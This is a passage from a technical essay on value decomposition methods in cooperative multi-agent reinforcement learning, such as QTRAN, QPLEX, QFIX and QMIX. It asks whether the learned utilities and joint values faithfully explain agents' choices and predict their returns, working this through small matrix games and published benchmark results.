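Several methods try to make the learned joint value more accurate by loosening its link to the agents' individual utilities. Each agent still acts on its own utilities, but they become a weaker guide to the joint value.

QTRAN, which Son and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a separate network for the joint value without any constraint on its shape. The agents' utilities only have to keep a certain relation to it. With a correction V for each joint history, the relation is

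$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)+V(\mathbf{h})\;\begin{cases}=Q_{joint}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) & \text{if } \mathbf{a} \text{ is the greedy joint action}\\[2pt] \ge Q_{joint}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) & \text{for every other } \mathbf{a}\end{cases}$$

These conditions are enough for IGM. The joint value of any non-greedy joint action is at most its corrected sum, which is at most the corrected sum of the greedy joint action, and that equals the greedy action's joint value. QTRAN enforces the conditions with two extra penalties in the loss rather than through the network's structure, so the agents' choices are guaranteed to maximise the joint value only once training has removed all violations.

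In the three-action game, QTRAN's joint network learned every payoff to within 0.02, and both agents preferred A. But the differences between each agent's utilities don't match the differences in payoff. If agent 2 switches from A to B while agent 1 plays A, the payoff falls by 20, yet agent 2's utilities for A and B, 4.16 and 2.29, differ by only 1.87. Agent 1's utilities for the same two actions differ by 5.90, although the game is symmetric. The inequality allows this because it sets only a lower limit on the sum of the utilities for a joint action that the agents won't take.

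Son and colleagues found that this looseness also harmed training, and proposed a stricter variant, QTRAN-alt. In a hunting task with four predators, where the team lost 1.5 points whenever one predator made a catch alone, QTRAN-alt reached a positive reward but the original version never did. Amato adds that the proofs show only that QTRAN satisfies IGM, although some readers have assumed they show it can represent every joint value compatible with IGM. He also notes that newer methods often outperform QTRAN.

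QPLEX builds IGM back into the structure. It splits each agent's utility into the value of the agent's best available action and the chosen action's shortfall from that value, which is zero for the greedy action and negative otherwise. The joint value is a term that doesn't depend on the actions, plus the shortfalls, each multiplied by a positive weight that may depend on the whole joint action. Any joint action other than the greedy one has at least one negative shortfall, so its joint value is lower, and the weights can make it lower by any amount.

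Hu, Cui and colleagues trained QPLEX on their version of the game too. It found A,A and learned its payoff of 12.0, but it learned a value of −44.4 for B,B, which earns 0. In a second game, where A,A earns 12 and any combination with a C earns 10, it again preferred A,A but gave C,C a joint value of −789.9. QPLEX can represent both games, so these errors come from training. When agents act mostly greedily, the data contain few examples of joint actions far from the preferred one, so there is little to correct the values learned for them.

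Weighted QMIX keeps a monotonic mixer and changes the loss, giving more weight to errors on promising joint actions. A plain sum is enough to show the effect. In the three-action game with payoff 8, give the error on A,A a weight of 1 and every other error a weight *w*. The best-fitting utilities are

$$Q(A)=-12+\frac{80}{5+4w},\qquad Q(B)=Q(C)=-\frac{16}{5+4w}$$

With equal weights, this gives the same utilities as before, −3.11 and −1.78. Once *w* falls below 0.75, each agent prefers A. At *w* = 0.1, the utilities are 2.81 for A and −2.96 for B and C, so the team earns 8. But the estimated joint value of B,B, which now has little weight in the fit, is −5.93 instead of the true 0.

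To apply such weights, a method must estimate which joint actions are promising. Weighted QMIX does this by training a less restricted joint value alongside the monotonic one. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that Weighted QMIX's theory assumes full observability, which Dec-POMDPs don't have.

Their own method, QFIX, is close to QPLEX but simpler. It takes a base method such as VDN or QMIX, subtracts the base method's highest joint value to obtain a joint shortfall, and multiplies that by one positive weight:

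$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=b(\mathbf{h})+w(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\Big(Q_{base}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})-\max_{\mathbf{a}'}Q_{base}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}')\Big),\qquad w>0$$

This is enough to represent the three-action game exactly. If both agents have a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B and C, and the base is the sum of their utilities, the shortfall is 0 when both play A, −1 when only one does and −2 when neither does. With *b* = 8 and weights of 20 and 4 on the two nonzero shortfalls, the joint values are 8, −12 and 0, which match the game's payoffs.

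But the weights would fit the game just as well if an agent's utilities were 1 for A, −99 for B and 0.99 for C. Baisero and colleagues write that a utility merely represents an ordering over actions. An exact fit with QFIX or QPLEX determines even less than that, because it fixes only the top action and leaves the others in any order.

Baisero and colleagues tested an additive form of QFIX, which adds a correction to the base method's joint value. They trained each method five times on each of nine scenarios from SMACv2, a newer StarCraft benchmark with randomly drawn units, using teams of 5, 10 and 20. The QFIX variants raised the performance of VDN and QMIX to about QPLEX's level or slightly above, and avoided the instability that QPLEX showed in two scenarios. In the largest Protoss scenario, the QFIX mixer built on VDN had 138,000 parameters, compared with 882,000 for QPLEX's mixer. In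 this form, the correction passes no gradient to the agents through the shortfall, so they learn through the base method. Their utilities may therefore be more orderly than the theory requires.

### Training without the constraint

Hu, Cui and colleagues removed QMIX's requirement that the mixer's weights be non-negative. The mixer can then fit any payoffs exactly, but the agents' individually preferred actions may not form the best joint action. Suppose each agent's utilities are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. An unconstrained mixer can use these utilities to identify the actions and assign all nine combinations their true payoffs, including the highest, 8 for A,A. The agents would still both play C and earn 0.

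Hu, Cui and colleagues argue that training avoids solutions that violate IGM. According to their theorem, if the agents explore by acting approximately greedily, every exact fit of this kind is an unstable saddle point, and only fits that satisfy IGM are stable.

The proof doesn't hold as stated. The loss it analyses is a weighted sum of squared errors and can't fall below zero, so an exact fit is a minimum and can't be a saddle point, where the loss would fall in some direction. The proof also assumes that moving one agent's action towards the optimum raises the payoff. But in the three-action game, if both agents choose B and one switches to A, its action in the optimum, the payoff falls from 0 to −12.

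The remaining evidence is experimental. In both matrix games, the unconstrained mixer recovered every payoff to one decimal place, and the agents preferred A. On three StarCraft maps and three simulated football tasks, with five runs each, the full method won more often than QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN.

The full method includes two other changes, though. Its training target uses the next joint action the team took, because without IGM the agents' greedy choices can no longer be used to find the highest joint value. It also gives the agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. When Hu, Cui and colleagues removed the constraint without making the other changes, the method did very poorly on a hard map. The full method did no better than QMIX on two other maps. Dropping monotonicity can evidently work, but the results don't show that training alone corrects the agents' preferences.

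### How much this matters in larger tasks

The three-action game was designed to make VDN and QMIX fail, and many tasks are easier for them. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hu, Harding and colleagues suspected that the reported advantages of QMIX's successors came from implementation details. They kept QMIX's monotonicity constraint and tuned its optimiser, exploration schedule, network size and similar settings for each StarCraft map. Its median win rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of the hardest maps and from 3% to 93% on another.

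They then gave several methods the same tuning procedure and compared them on nine hard maps and a predator-prey task.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| QMIX | 94.9% |
| QPLEX | 92.5% |
| VDN | 91.2% |
| Weighted QMIX | 90.5% |

The differences are small and each median comes from only five runs, so these results are weak evidence that QMIX is the best of the four. They better support the conclusion that the constraint reduces performance only slightly in these tasks. Newer comparisons, including those of Hu, Cui and colleagues, should also be read with caution, because tuning alone can change QMIX's win rate by 90 points or more.

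QMIX can also learn tasks that require teamwork. In Hu, Harding and colleagues' task, two predators had to catch the prey together, and QMIX earned a return of 40, slightly higher than the 39 earned by QPLEX and Weighted QMIX. Son and colleagues' version penalized a predator for making a catch alone. With a penalty of 0.5, all three of their methods learned to hunt. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or more, the VDN and QMIX teams learned to run away from the prey. A joint catch still earned a point, but a predator that approached the prey in training was too often alone.

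Redundancy causes a related problem, which Bhustali and colleagues studied in maintenance planning. They simulated a system of four deteriorating components. Each component had its own agent, which could repair it, inspect it or do nothing. They varied the number of working components the system needed, from one to all four. The system was small enough that they could compute a near-optimal central plan for comparison. The table gives the discounted cost of the best of ten training runs, so lower is better.

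| Working components needed | Central plan | QMIX | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 747.54 | 747.53 | 746.64 |
| 3 of 4 | 303.93 | 309.16 | 309.25 |
| 2 of 4 | 138.59 | 144.31 | 148.93 |
| 1 of 4 | 50.41 | 56.71 | 58.18 |

With no redundancy, QMIX and VDN both match the central plan to within sampling error. When one component is enough, QMIX costs 12.5% more than the plan and VDN costs 15.4% more.

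A two-agent repair game helps explain why. Both components have failed, repairing them costs 10 and 20, and a system failure costs 100. If the system needs both components, the best joint action is to repair both. If it needs only one, the best is to repair the cheaper one. In data where each agent repairs half the time, VDN scores repairing 40 higher than not repairing for agent 1 and 30 higher for agent 2, in both systems. An agent's repair prevents the failure only when its partner also repairs if both components are needed, and only when its partner doesn't if one is enough. Each case occurs half the time, so averaging over the partner's actions removes the difference between the systems. Both agents therefore repair in both systems, and in the redundant one the team pays 30 instead of 10.

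Bhustali and colleagues prove this for general costs and make a similar argument for monotonic mixers. But their proof for VDN gives every joint action equal weight, and VDN can find the best joint action when the data weights them differently. For example, if agent 1 repairs 95% of the time in the data, agent 2's gap in the redundant system is 0.05 × 100 − 20 = −15, so agent 2 correctly leaves its component alone.

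Factorisation is probably not the whole cause of the losses in the larger system either. Methods that don't decompose a value also did worse as redundancy grew. In one of them, every agent always had full information and only the choices were made separately, yet it still cost 6.8% more than the central plan. The researchers offer the mismatch with factorisation only as a likely explanation.

### Right about the action, wrong about the reason

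The more freely one of these methods can represent the team's payoffs, the less we can infer from its utilities. The last column below assumes that the fit is exact and no mixing weight is zero.

| Method | Do separate greedy choices maximise the learned joint value? | What the fit determines about one agent's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | Always | The gaps between actions |
| QMIX, Weighted QMIX | Always | The order of the actions |
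| QPLEX, QFIX | Always | The top action |
| QTRAN | Once the penalties reach zero | The top action, with limits on the others |
| Unconstrained mixer | Not guaranteed | No preference at all |

In every row, the agent still takes the permitted action with the highest utility. "Agent 1 played C because its utility for C was highest" is true of the VDN run in the three-action game, and would be true even if the reward for A,A were 8,000. But the utilities can't support the further claim that C's utility was highest because C was best for the team. They are also unreliable guides to the actions the agent didn't take. A QPLEX agent may choose correctly while its training-time joint value for a harmless alternative is −790.

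This kind of error is hard to notice by examining one agent at a time. If an engineer starts from the VDN team's choice of C and B and changes only one agent's action, the team earns either 0 or −12, so each agent's choice seems justified. The team earns 8 only when both agents switch to A together.

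## What changes when the state and the training networks are removed?

Removing QMIX's mixer takes no information away from the agents, because only the mixer received the state. But the mixer used the state when it shaped the agents' utilities during training, so an explanation based on the joint value can imply that an agent had information it lacked.

Suppose two robots deliver supplies, and robot 1 can take a road or a tunnel. Neither robot can tell whether the tunnel is wet or dry, and robot 2's actions don't affect the reward.

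| Robot 1's route | Reward if the tunnel is wet (80% of the time) | Reward if it is dry (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tunnel | 4 | 8 | 4.8 |

Robot 1's history is the same whether the tunnel is dry or wet, so if it goes through a dry tunnel with exploration off, it would have gone through a wet one too. An engineer with access to the simulator's state might say the robot went through because the tunnel was dry, but that explanation would be false.

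### Two states that look alike

*Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Jin and Tang, 2022) gives a general result about this gap. It calls an observation insufficient if the state can change while the observation stays the same, and a decomposition lossy if, in some state, the agents' greedy choices differ from the joint action with the highest joint value.

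Their proof is by contradiction. Take two states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that give every agent the same history, and assume that the decomposition is not lossy. Then

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(s_1,\mathbf{a})=\big(\arg\max_{a_i} Q_i(h_i,a_i)\big)_{i=1}^{n}=\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(s_2,\mathbf{a})$$

The middle term depends only on the histories, so it is the same in both states, and the same joint action must be best in both. The robots' task cannot meet this requirement, because the best route is the road when the tunnel is wet and the tunnel when it is dry. Robot 1 will therefore choose wrongly in one of the two states, whatever its utilities are.

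Hong and colleagues add that different states can't share a best joint action in practical applications. That is too strong, because if the dry tunnel were worth 4.5, the road would be best in both states and the robots would lose nothing. But one example is enough to prove the result, which is only that lossy cases exist.

The loss comes from the robots' limited view and would occur even without value decomposition. If robot 1 knew the state, the team could average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6. Since it doesn't, no policy can average more than 5.

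Hong and colleagues' second claim is about value decomposition in particular. Because each training target includes the next step's joint value, an error at one step enters the target for the step before. They write the total error at time *t* as

$$\text{Error}_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\big(e_{dec}(k)+e_{other}(k)\big)$$

where *e_dec* is the error from missing information, *e_other* is the error from everything else, and *T* is the last step. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 at each of 50 steps adds up to almost 4, in battles where a StarCraft team can earn at most 20. Errors with opposite signs would partly cancel, so the total is often smaller.

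### Learning from agents that receive the state

To stop this accumulation, Hong and colleagues proposed IGM-DA, which trains two networks per agent. The expert network receives the state, and a mixer combines the experts' utilities in the usual way, so the targets contain no error from missing information. The learner network receives only local observations and learns to copy the expert's choices. As in the imitation learning method DAgger, the learners choose the actions during data collection, so they learn what the experts would do in situations the learners themselves reach.

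The learner's numbers now reflect how often the expert would choose each action, rather than utilities. Hong and colleagues show that the ideal number for an action is the share of training samples with that observation in which the expert would choose it. In the robot example, the expert takes the road whenever the tunnel is wet, so the learner's numbers are 0.8 for the road and 0.2 for the tunnel. These are easier to interpret than a QMIX utility because an engineer can read 0.8 as meaning that a fully informed expert would have taken the road in about 80% of the training situations with the same observation.

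However, such a vote does not reflect how much is at stake. If the dry tunnel were worth 15, the tunnel would be the better choice, with an average of 6.2, but the vote would still be 80 to 20 for the road. Fully informed experts also never show how to gather information. In Dec-Tiger, a classic test problem that Amato describes, the agents must work out which of two doors hides a tiger, and they can listen before opening one. An expert that knows where the tiger is has no reason to listen, so its learners get no examples of listening.

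Hong and colleagues tested IGM-DA on six StarCraft maps by adding it to QMIX, QPLEX and DMIX, a related method that learns whole distributions of returns. They cut the soldiers' sight range from 9 to 0, so each soldier observed only its own attributes and available actions.

| Method | Average win rate alone | With IGM-DA |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 47.8% | 68.9% |
| QPLEX | 41.0% | 63.1% |
| DMIX | 50.4% | 67.0% |

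The averages combine very different results from different maps. With three Stalkers against five Zealots, adding IGM-DA raised QMIX's win rate from 1.9% to 43.9%. With eight Marines on each side, QMIX alone won 98.3% of its battles, so even nearly blind agents may have all the information they need on that map. At the normal sight range, IGM-DA gave no reliable improvement, and on the Stalker map it did worse than the original methods. Missing information can therefore seriously harm training, but these results show this mainly when agents are artificially made nearly blind.

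*Double Distillation Network for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures the gap between informed and uninformed agents more directly. It trains a teacher network that receives the state and a student network that receives only local observations, and reports win rates for both.

| StarCraft map | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 97.0% | 93.2% |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 71.9% | 54.0% |
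| Mixed team of 10 (MMM2) | 87.9% | 60.4% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 87.8% | 40.1% |

Missing information doesn't explain the whole gap. On the last map, the student of an earlier method called PTDE won 67.4% of its battles, although its teacher won only 77.6%. PTDE benefited from parallel training, but its result shows that students can win far more than 40% of battles with local observations, so the student that won 40.1% must also have copied its teacher imperfectly. Whatever the cause, the teacher's values explain this student's behavior poorly, since the teacher loses about one battle in eight and the student loses more than half.

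Amato says that methods which decentralise a central solution are uncommon, because most central policies have no decentralised equivalent. For example, if two agents each receive one of two signals and choose one of two actions, a central controller has 256 possible deterministic policies, but only 16 of them can be carried out by agents that each see only their own signal.

### The best action on average and the best in each state

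If agents can't observe the state that determines the best action, giving that state to the mixer might teach them to act as if they could. In Dec-Tiger, they might learn to open a door without listening, because opening the safe door has the highest joint value in each state. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024) examined this risk in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and pointed out that the theory behind QMIX and QPLEX uses only histories, while the working versions also use the state.

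They first restated IGM for joint values that depend on the state as well as the joint history. Under their version, History-State IGM, the agents' greedy choices must maximise the average joint value over the states that are possible given the joint history:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\mid\mathbf{h}}\big[Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},s,\mathbf{a})\big]=\big(\arg\max_{a_i} Q_i(h_i,a_i)\big)_{i=1}^{n}$$

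History-State IGM is a weaker condition than maximising the joint value in every state. With the robots' actual rewards, the road has the highest average, so utilities that rank the road first satisfy History-State IGM, but no utilities satisfy the stronger condition.

QMIX's learned joint value, however, always satisfies the stronger condition. Because the mixer is monotonic, the agents' greedy choices have the highest joint value in any fixed state. The utilities don't depend on the state, so these choices are the same in every state and also have the highest average joint value, whatever the probabilities of the states. The same holds for QPLEX, because its positive weights can change how far an action's value falls below the maximum in some states, but never which action has the maximum.

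From this, Marchesini and colleagues conclude that the state adds no bias to QMIX or QPLEX beyond what versions without the state would have. They couldn't extend the proof to Weighted QMIX, probably because it also trains a less restricted joint value, whose best action can change with the state.

The two papers are consistent because they are about different joint values. Hong and colleagues' proof needs a joint value whose best action differs between states that look alike. The robots' actual rewards have this property, but QMIX can't learn a joint value that does. The agents' choices therefore always agree with what QMIX has learned, and the loss shows up as an error in the learned values. Marchesini and colleagues similarly write that the mixer's own restrictions are broad enough to absorb any bias from the state.

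But their proof doesn't compare what QMIX would learn with and without the state, and the preferred action can differ. In the robot example, QMIX must rank the same route first in both states, either the road or the tunnel. The table shows the joint values that best fit the rewards in each case, if the data contain both routes equally often. The last column gives the sum of the squared errors, weighted by how often each state occurs.

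| | Road, wet | Tunnel, wet | Road, dry | Tunnel, dry | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rewards | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 | |
| Best fit with the road first | 5 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Best fit with the tunnel first | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 8 | 0.4 |

The second fit is better, so a QMIX team that minimised its loss exactly would take the tunnel and average 4.8. Without the state, the mixer could learn only the average rewards, 5 for the road and 4.8 for the tunnel, and the robot would take the road. The state changes the outcome because squared errors give extra weight to the dry tunnel's rare but large advantage. As in the three-action game, training in small steps could end with either ranking, because switching between them means passing through a tie, which has a higher error (1.3). This is an invented one-step example, so it doesn't show how often the effect occurs in practice.

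The example also shows the kind of error that accumulates. In the tunnel-first fit, the joint value of taking the tunnel averages 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.2, but the actual average reward is 4.8. In a longer task, this would make the target for the previous step about 0.4 too high.

In QPLEX's theory, the weights depend on the joint history, but the published implementations use the state instead. Marchesini and colleagues show that these versions can't represent every joint value that satisfies IGM. The state may not be necessary, because in some of their tests, teams did as well or better when the mixer received random noise or zeros in its place.

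Removing the state from the mixer wouldn't close the information gap, because even History-State IGM refers to the joint history, which no single agent has. If robot 2 could detect whether the tunnel was wet but couldn't communicate this to robot 1, the joint history would reveal the best route, but robot 1 would still have to make the same choice whether the tunnel was wet or dry.

### Values that train a policy and then disappear

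Unlike VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, factored actor-critic methods discard the utilities after training. They deploy only the actors, which are separate policy networks, one per agent, that turn that agent's history into an action. A critic estimates the team's future reward from per-agent utilities, and training uses this estimate to improve the actors.

Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*, built such a method with a QMIX-style critic. An agent with continuous actions adjusts its action in the direction that raises the joint value:

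$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial a_i}=\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\cdot\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial a_i}$$

Because the utilities don't choose actions, the first factor may be negative, and the critic doesn't need to be monotonic or satisfy IGM. Peng and colleagues also trained a critic without the monotonicity constraint, and it solved some tasks that their other critics couldn't.

This freedom can make the utilities misleading. Suppose an agent's critic network assigns 3 to advancing and 1 to holding, and the mixer multiplies this utility by −2. Advancing then contributes −6 to the joint value and holding contributes −2, so the agent learns to hold, even though holding has the lower utility. Someone who read these numbers like QMIX utilities would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers to advance.

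The way the critic trains the actors can also determine what the team does. In MADDPG, an older actor-critic method, each agent improves its own action while treating its teammates' actions as fixed. Peng and colleagues tested this on a two-agent game in which the reward rises along a narrow path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and falls everywhere else. At the starting point, neither agent gains by changing only its own action, and MADDPG got stuck there. When they changed the training to improve all agents' actions together, the agents found the best joint action. A reader can't tell from the critic's utilities which of these procedures trained the actors.

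Other methods connect the critic to the actors differently. DOP's critic is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, and each agent's utility guides the updates to its actor. This links utilities to behaviour more closely than in the non-monotonic version of FACMAC, but DOP also discards the utilities after training. In LICA, a hypernetwork uses the state to produce weights that combine the agents' actions directly into a joint value.

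Amato criticises LICA's critic because it receives the state but not the agents' histories. In Dec-Tiger, a critic that estimates the value of the state alone can learn only two values, one for each position of the tiger. A team that has heard the tiger on the left ten times in a row should expect more reward than a team that has heard nothing, but this critic assigns both teams the same value, so listening seems to achieve nothing. A critic that receives both the histories and the state avoids this problem because averaging its values over the possible states gives the correct value for the histories.

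A saved critic can help an investigator explain why training pushed a policy in a certain direction, especially together with copies of the actors from the same point in training. But altering the critic after training wouldn't change the agent's actions, so a faithful explanation of the agent's choice has to be about the actor.

### Pairwise values that stay in use

Coordination graphs keep more of the joint value at deployment. They link some pairs of agents and give each linked pair a value for every combination of their two actions:

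$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)+\sum_{(i,j)\in E} Q_{ij}(h_i,h_j,a_i,a_j)$$

Here *E* is the set of linked pairs. The agents can't each maximise this sum alone, so they exchange messages before acting. In Son and colleagues' three-action game, where the best joint action is A,A, the pairwise values can be the nine payoffs. Agent 2 sends agent 1 the best total available for each of agent 1's actions, which is 8 for A and 0 for B or C. Agent 1 picks A and reports its choice, and agent 2 then picks A too. In larger teams, message passing finds the best joint action if the links form a tree, but can miss it if they form loops.

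An explanation of agent 1's choice can now correctly mention agent 2. For example, agent 1 played A because A had the highest total when agent 2's best reply was included. An explanation can also mention what another agent observed. If robot 2 could see the tunnel, the pairwise values could use robot 2's history, and robot 1 could take the tunnel only when it was dry. The explanation that failed earlier, "robot 1 took the tunnel because it was dry", would then be faithful. But this team has to communicate during deployment, while QMIX agents do not.

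The totals also don't determine how value is split between an agent's own values and the pairwise values. If we subtract 3 from agent 1's own value for A and add 3 to every pairwise value in which it plays A, every total stays the same. An engineer can therefore cite the totals the agents compared, but can't say how much of agent 1's reason for playing A came from its partner.

### What an explainer can claim

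| Method | What chooses the action at deployment | What the values support | What they don't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX, QPLEX | Each agent's utilities | "It took the permitted action with the highest utility, given its history" | That it responded to facts found only in the state |
| Students that copy state-informed teachers | A student network with local observations | "Its own output was highest for this action"; with IGM-DA, roughly how often the expert would have agreed | That the teacher's reasons in this state were the student's |
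| FACMAC, DOP, LICA | Each agent's policy network | "The critic pushed the policy this way during training" | That the critic's values chose this action |
| Coordination graphs | Individual and pairwise values, through messages | "This action was part of the joint action that the messages selected" | How much of the reason came from one agent or one pair |

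## Do the values predict what the deployed team achieves?

On the prediction reading, a joint value of 9 means that the team will collect 9 more points of discounted reward on average. Anyone with the simulator can test this by logging the joint value at many moments, letting the agents act greedily from each one, and comparing the values with the discounted rewards that follow. The values are calibrated if positions valued at 9 lead to 9 points on average, positions valued at 4 lead to 4, and so on.

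A test of the joint value has to compare it with the sum of the team's discounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives 50 steps later counts as 6.05. Win rate can't replace this test, because a team can win every battle even when its joint value is far too high.

### Why the values drift upwards

Q-learning's target uses the highest of several estimates, which is often an overestimate. This is called maximisation bias. If an agent has five actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate is off by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, the errors average zero, but the highest of the five estimates averages 0.2. The bias is largest when the actions are about equally good, so the choice between them matters little, and it mostly disappears when one action is clearly better than the others.

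In a team the bias adds up. VDN's highest joint value is the sum of every agent's highest utility, so three such agents produce a bias of 0.6. A mixer also multiplies each agent's share by the slope of the joint value in that agent's utility. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, give a different limit for *n* agents with |A| actions each:

$$\text{bias}\le\sigma\sqrt{2n\ln|A|}$$

Here σ is the typical size of the error in a joint value. With σ fixed, four times as many agents double this upper limit on the bias. VDN's bias quadruples in the example above, which is consistent with the formula because summing the errors of more agents makes σ larger. An upper limit can rise without the bias rising, so the formula does not confirm Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger teams overestimate more.

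Like the errors from missing information, this bias accumulates from step to step. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.99, a bias of 0.6 at every step would raise the values by about 59.

QMIX's mixer can make this worse. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, start from a joint value that is exactly right and a target that is too high by Δy. After one training step with learning rate α, the joint value has risen by about

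$$2\alpha\,\Delta y\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\right)^{2}$$

The slopes are squared because each one is applied twice. It first scales the correction passed back to the agent's utility, and then scales the effect of the utility's change on the joint value. In the earlier example of advancing and holding, the mixing weights were 2 and 0.5 in state *s*, and 0.1 and 3 in *s′*. Their squares add up to 4.25 in *s* and 9.01 in *s′*, so the same error in the target would raise the joint value about twice as much in *s′*.

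A target that was too low would pull the joint value down just as strongly. Steep slopes therefore only amplify a bias, which in this case comes from the maximisation.

Yang and colleagues define overestimation as an error that raises the values of all joint actions above the truth. They also distinguish it from the misfit that monotonicity causes, which overstates the values of some joint actions and understates others, as in the three-action game.

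### A forecast that never settles

A small game from Wang and colleagues shows that a misfit can also raise values without any noise. Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2. The team earns 1 if both choose action 1 and nothing otherwise. The game repeats forever unless both agents choose action 2, which moves the team permanently to a second state where it earns nothing.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a team that always chooses action 1 earns a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose VDN starts with this correct value and is then fitted to the next round of targets, using data in which all four joint actions appear equally often.

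| Joint action | Target | VDN's best fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 1, 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 2, 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 2 |

One agent's switch to action 2 costs the team 1 point, and the other agent's switch then costs 9 more. A sum can't represent this, so it charges 5 for each switch, and the best joint action ends up 2 points too high. The 12 then enters the next round's targets, which give 14.25, then 16.78, and more than 5,700 after 50 rounds. For a discount factor γ, each round turns the old value *V* into

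$$V_{new}=\tfrac{5}{4}\gamma V+\tfrac{3}{4}$$

The value grows without limit when 5γ/4 is above 1, that is, for discount factors between 0.8 and 1. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens from any starting values, and VDN's value also diverged when they trained networks on the game. Below 0.8 the value settles but can still be badly wrong. At 0.75 it settles at 12, while the team collects 4.

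Both agents prefer action 1 in all of these rounds, and action 1 is the best choice. The agents' utilities correctly explain their choices, but the joint value is off by thousands of points as a forecast of the team's score.

The error shrinks when the data resemble the deployed team's behaviour. If each agent chooses action 2 with probability *q*, the update becomes

$$V_{new}=\gamma(1+q^{2})V+1-q^{2}$$

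Agents that act randomly one time in ten and greedily otherwise choose action 2 with probability 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value then settles at 10.20, close to the true value of 10.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If exploration is rare enough and the task has a single best policy, VDN has at least one stable set of values whose greedy actions are optimal. They prove that training stays near such a solution once it gets there, but not that it will get there. In their runs on the two-state game, the values stayed stable when one action in ten, or one in a hundred, in the data was random.

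They also prove that a method able to represent every joint value that satisfies IGM converges to the correct values on any mix of data that includes every joint action. The proof assumes exact fits and observations that reveal the state. QPLEX and QTRAN are meant to be this flexible, but measurements on trained networks don't confirm the guarantee.

### Measured against real returns

Pan, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, compared joint values with the rewards the team received. In their main task, three slow predators had to surround a faster prey that already knew how to escape. At regular points in training, the researchers drew 100 states from the replay data and averaged their joint values. They then ran the greedy team from the same states and averaged the discounted rewards it collected.

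QMIX's joint value grew without bound, and the team's performance collapsed. Weighted QMIX also had a large and rapidly growing overestimation bias. VDN, QTRAN, QPLEX and MADDPG all overestimated substantially too, though VDN's values rose more slowly near the end of training. MADDPG doesn't decompose its value, so decomposition can't be the only cause of the overestimation.

The collapse happened even though the QMIX implementation already used double Q-learning, a standard safeguard. One copy of the networks picks the next action and another evaluates it, so an overestimate in one copy doesn't automatically enter the target. Pan and colleagues then tried taking the lower of two estimates for each agent's utility. The utilities grew more slowly, but the mixer's slopes kept rising, and so did the joint value. When they penalised large slopes instead, the utilities grew to compensate. Combining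 both measures also failed. The same freedom of scale that makes QMIX's utilities hard to compare let the error move from one part of the network to another.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss for the distance between the joint value and the discounted return in the stored episode, which ties the joint value to rewards the team actually collected. The penalty stopped the explosion and stabilised learning, but the values remained too high. One variant applied the penalty only when the joint value exceeded the stored return, which happened 94.4% of the time on average. Part of this gap may be legitimate, because a current greedy team should do better than the stored episodes, which include random moves and play by older, weaker versions of the team.

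The full method also replaces the maximum in the target with a weighted average of the values of the greedy joint action and the joint actions that differ from it in one agent's action. It had the smallest bias of all the methods in the predator-prey test. On StarCraft maps, it won more battles than QMIX and had lower joint values, but Pan and colleagues don't compare those values with real returns, so the lower values aren't necessarily more accurate. However, a StarCraft team can earn at most 20 points per battle, so any joint value above 20 must be wrong.

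Newer remedies still lower the target. Yang and colleagues train several copies of the networks, use the lowest estimate from a random subset, and penalise large mixing weights. In *QSIM*, Li and colleagues average over the same near-greedy joint actions as Pan's method, but give more weight to actions whose consequences resemble the greedy action's. They report substantially less overestimation in several value decompositions, on StarCraft and other tasks.

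They also prove that their target is never higher than the usual one. This is true of any average that includes actions below the maximum, even if the original value was correct. Suppose the greedy joint action is worth 10, its neighbours are worth 6, and the average gives the neighbours 30% of the weight. The target uses 8.8, although a deployed team that always takes the greedy action would collect 10. A method can therefore reduce overestimation and still forecast poorly, so the comparison with realised returns matters.

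### What the clock already predicts

A joint value that matches returns on average may still reflect very little about the situation. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents on SMAC, the standard StarCraft benchmark, in which each map starts with the same units in the same positions. The agents received only their own label and the current time step, so they couldn't detect enemies, teammates or their own health.

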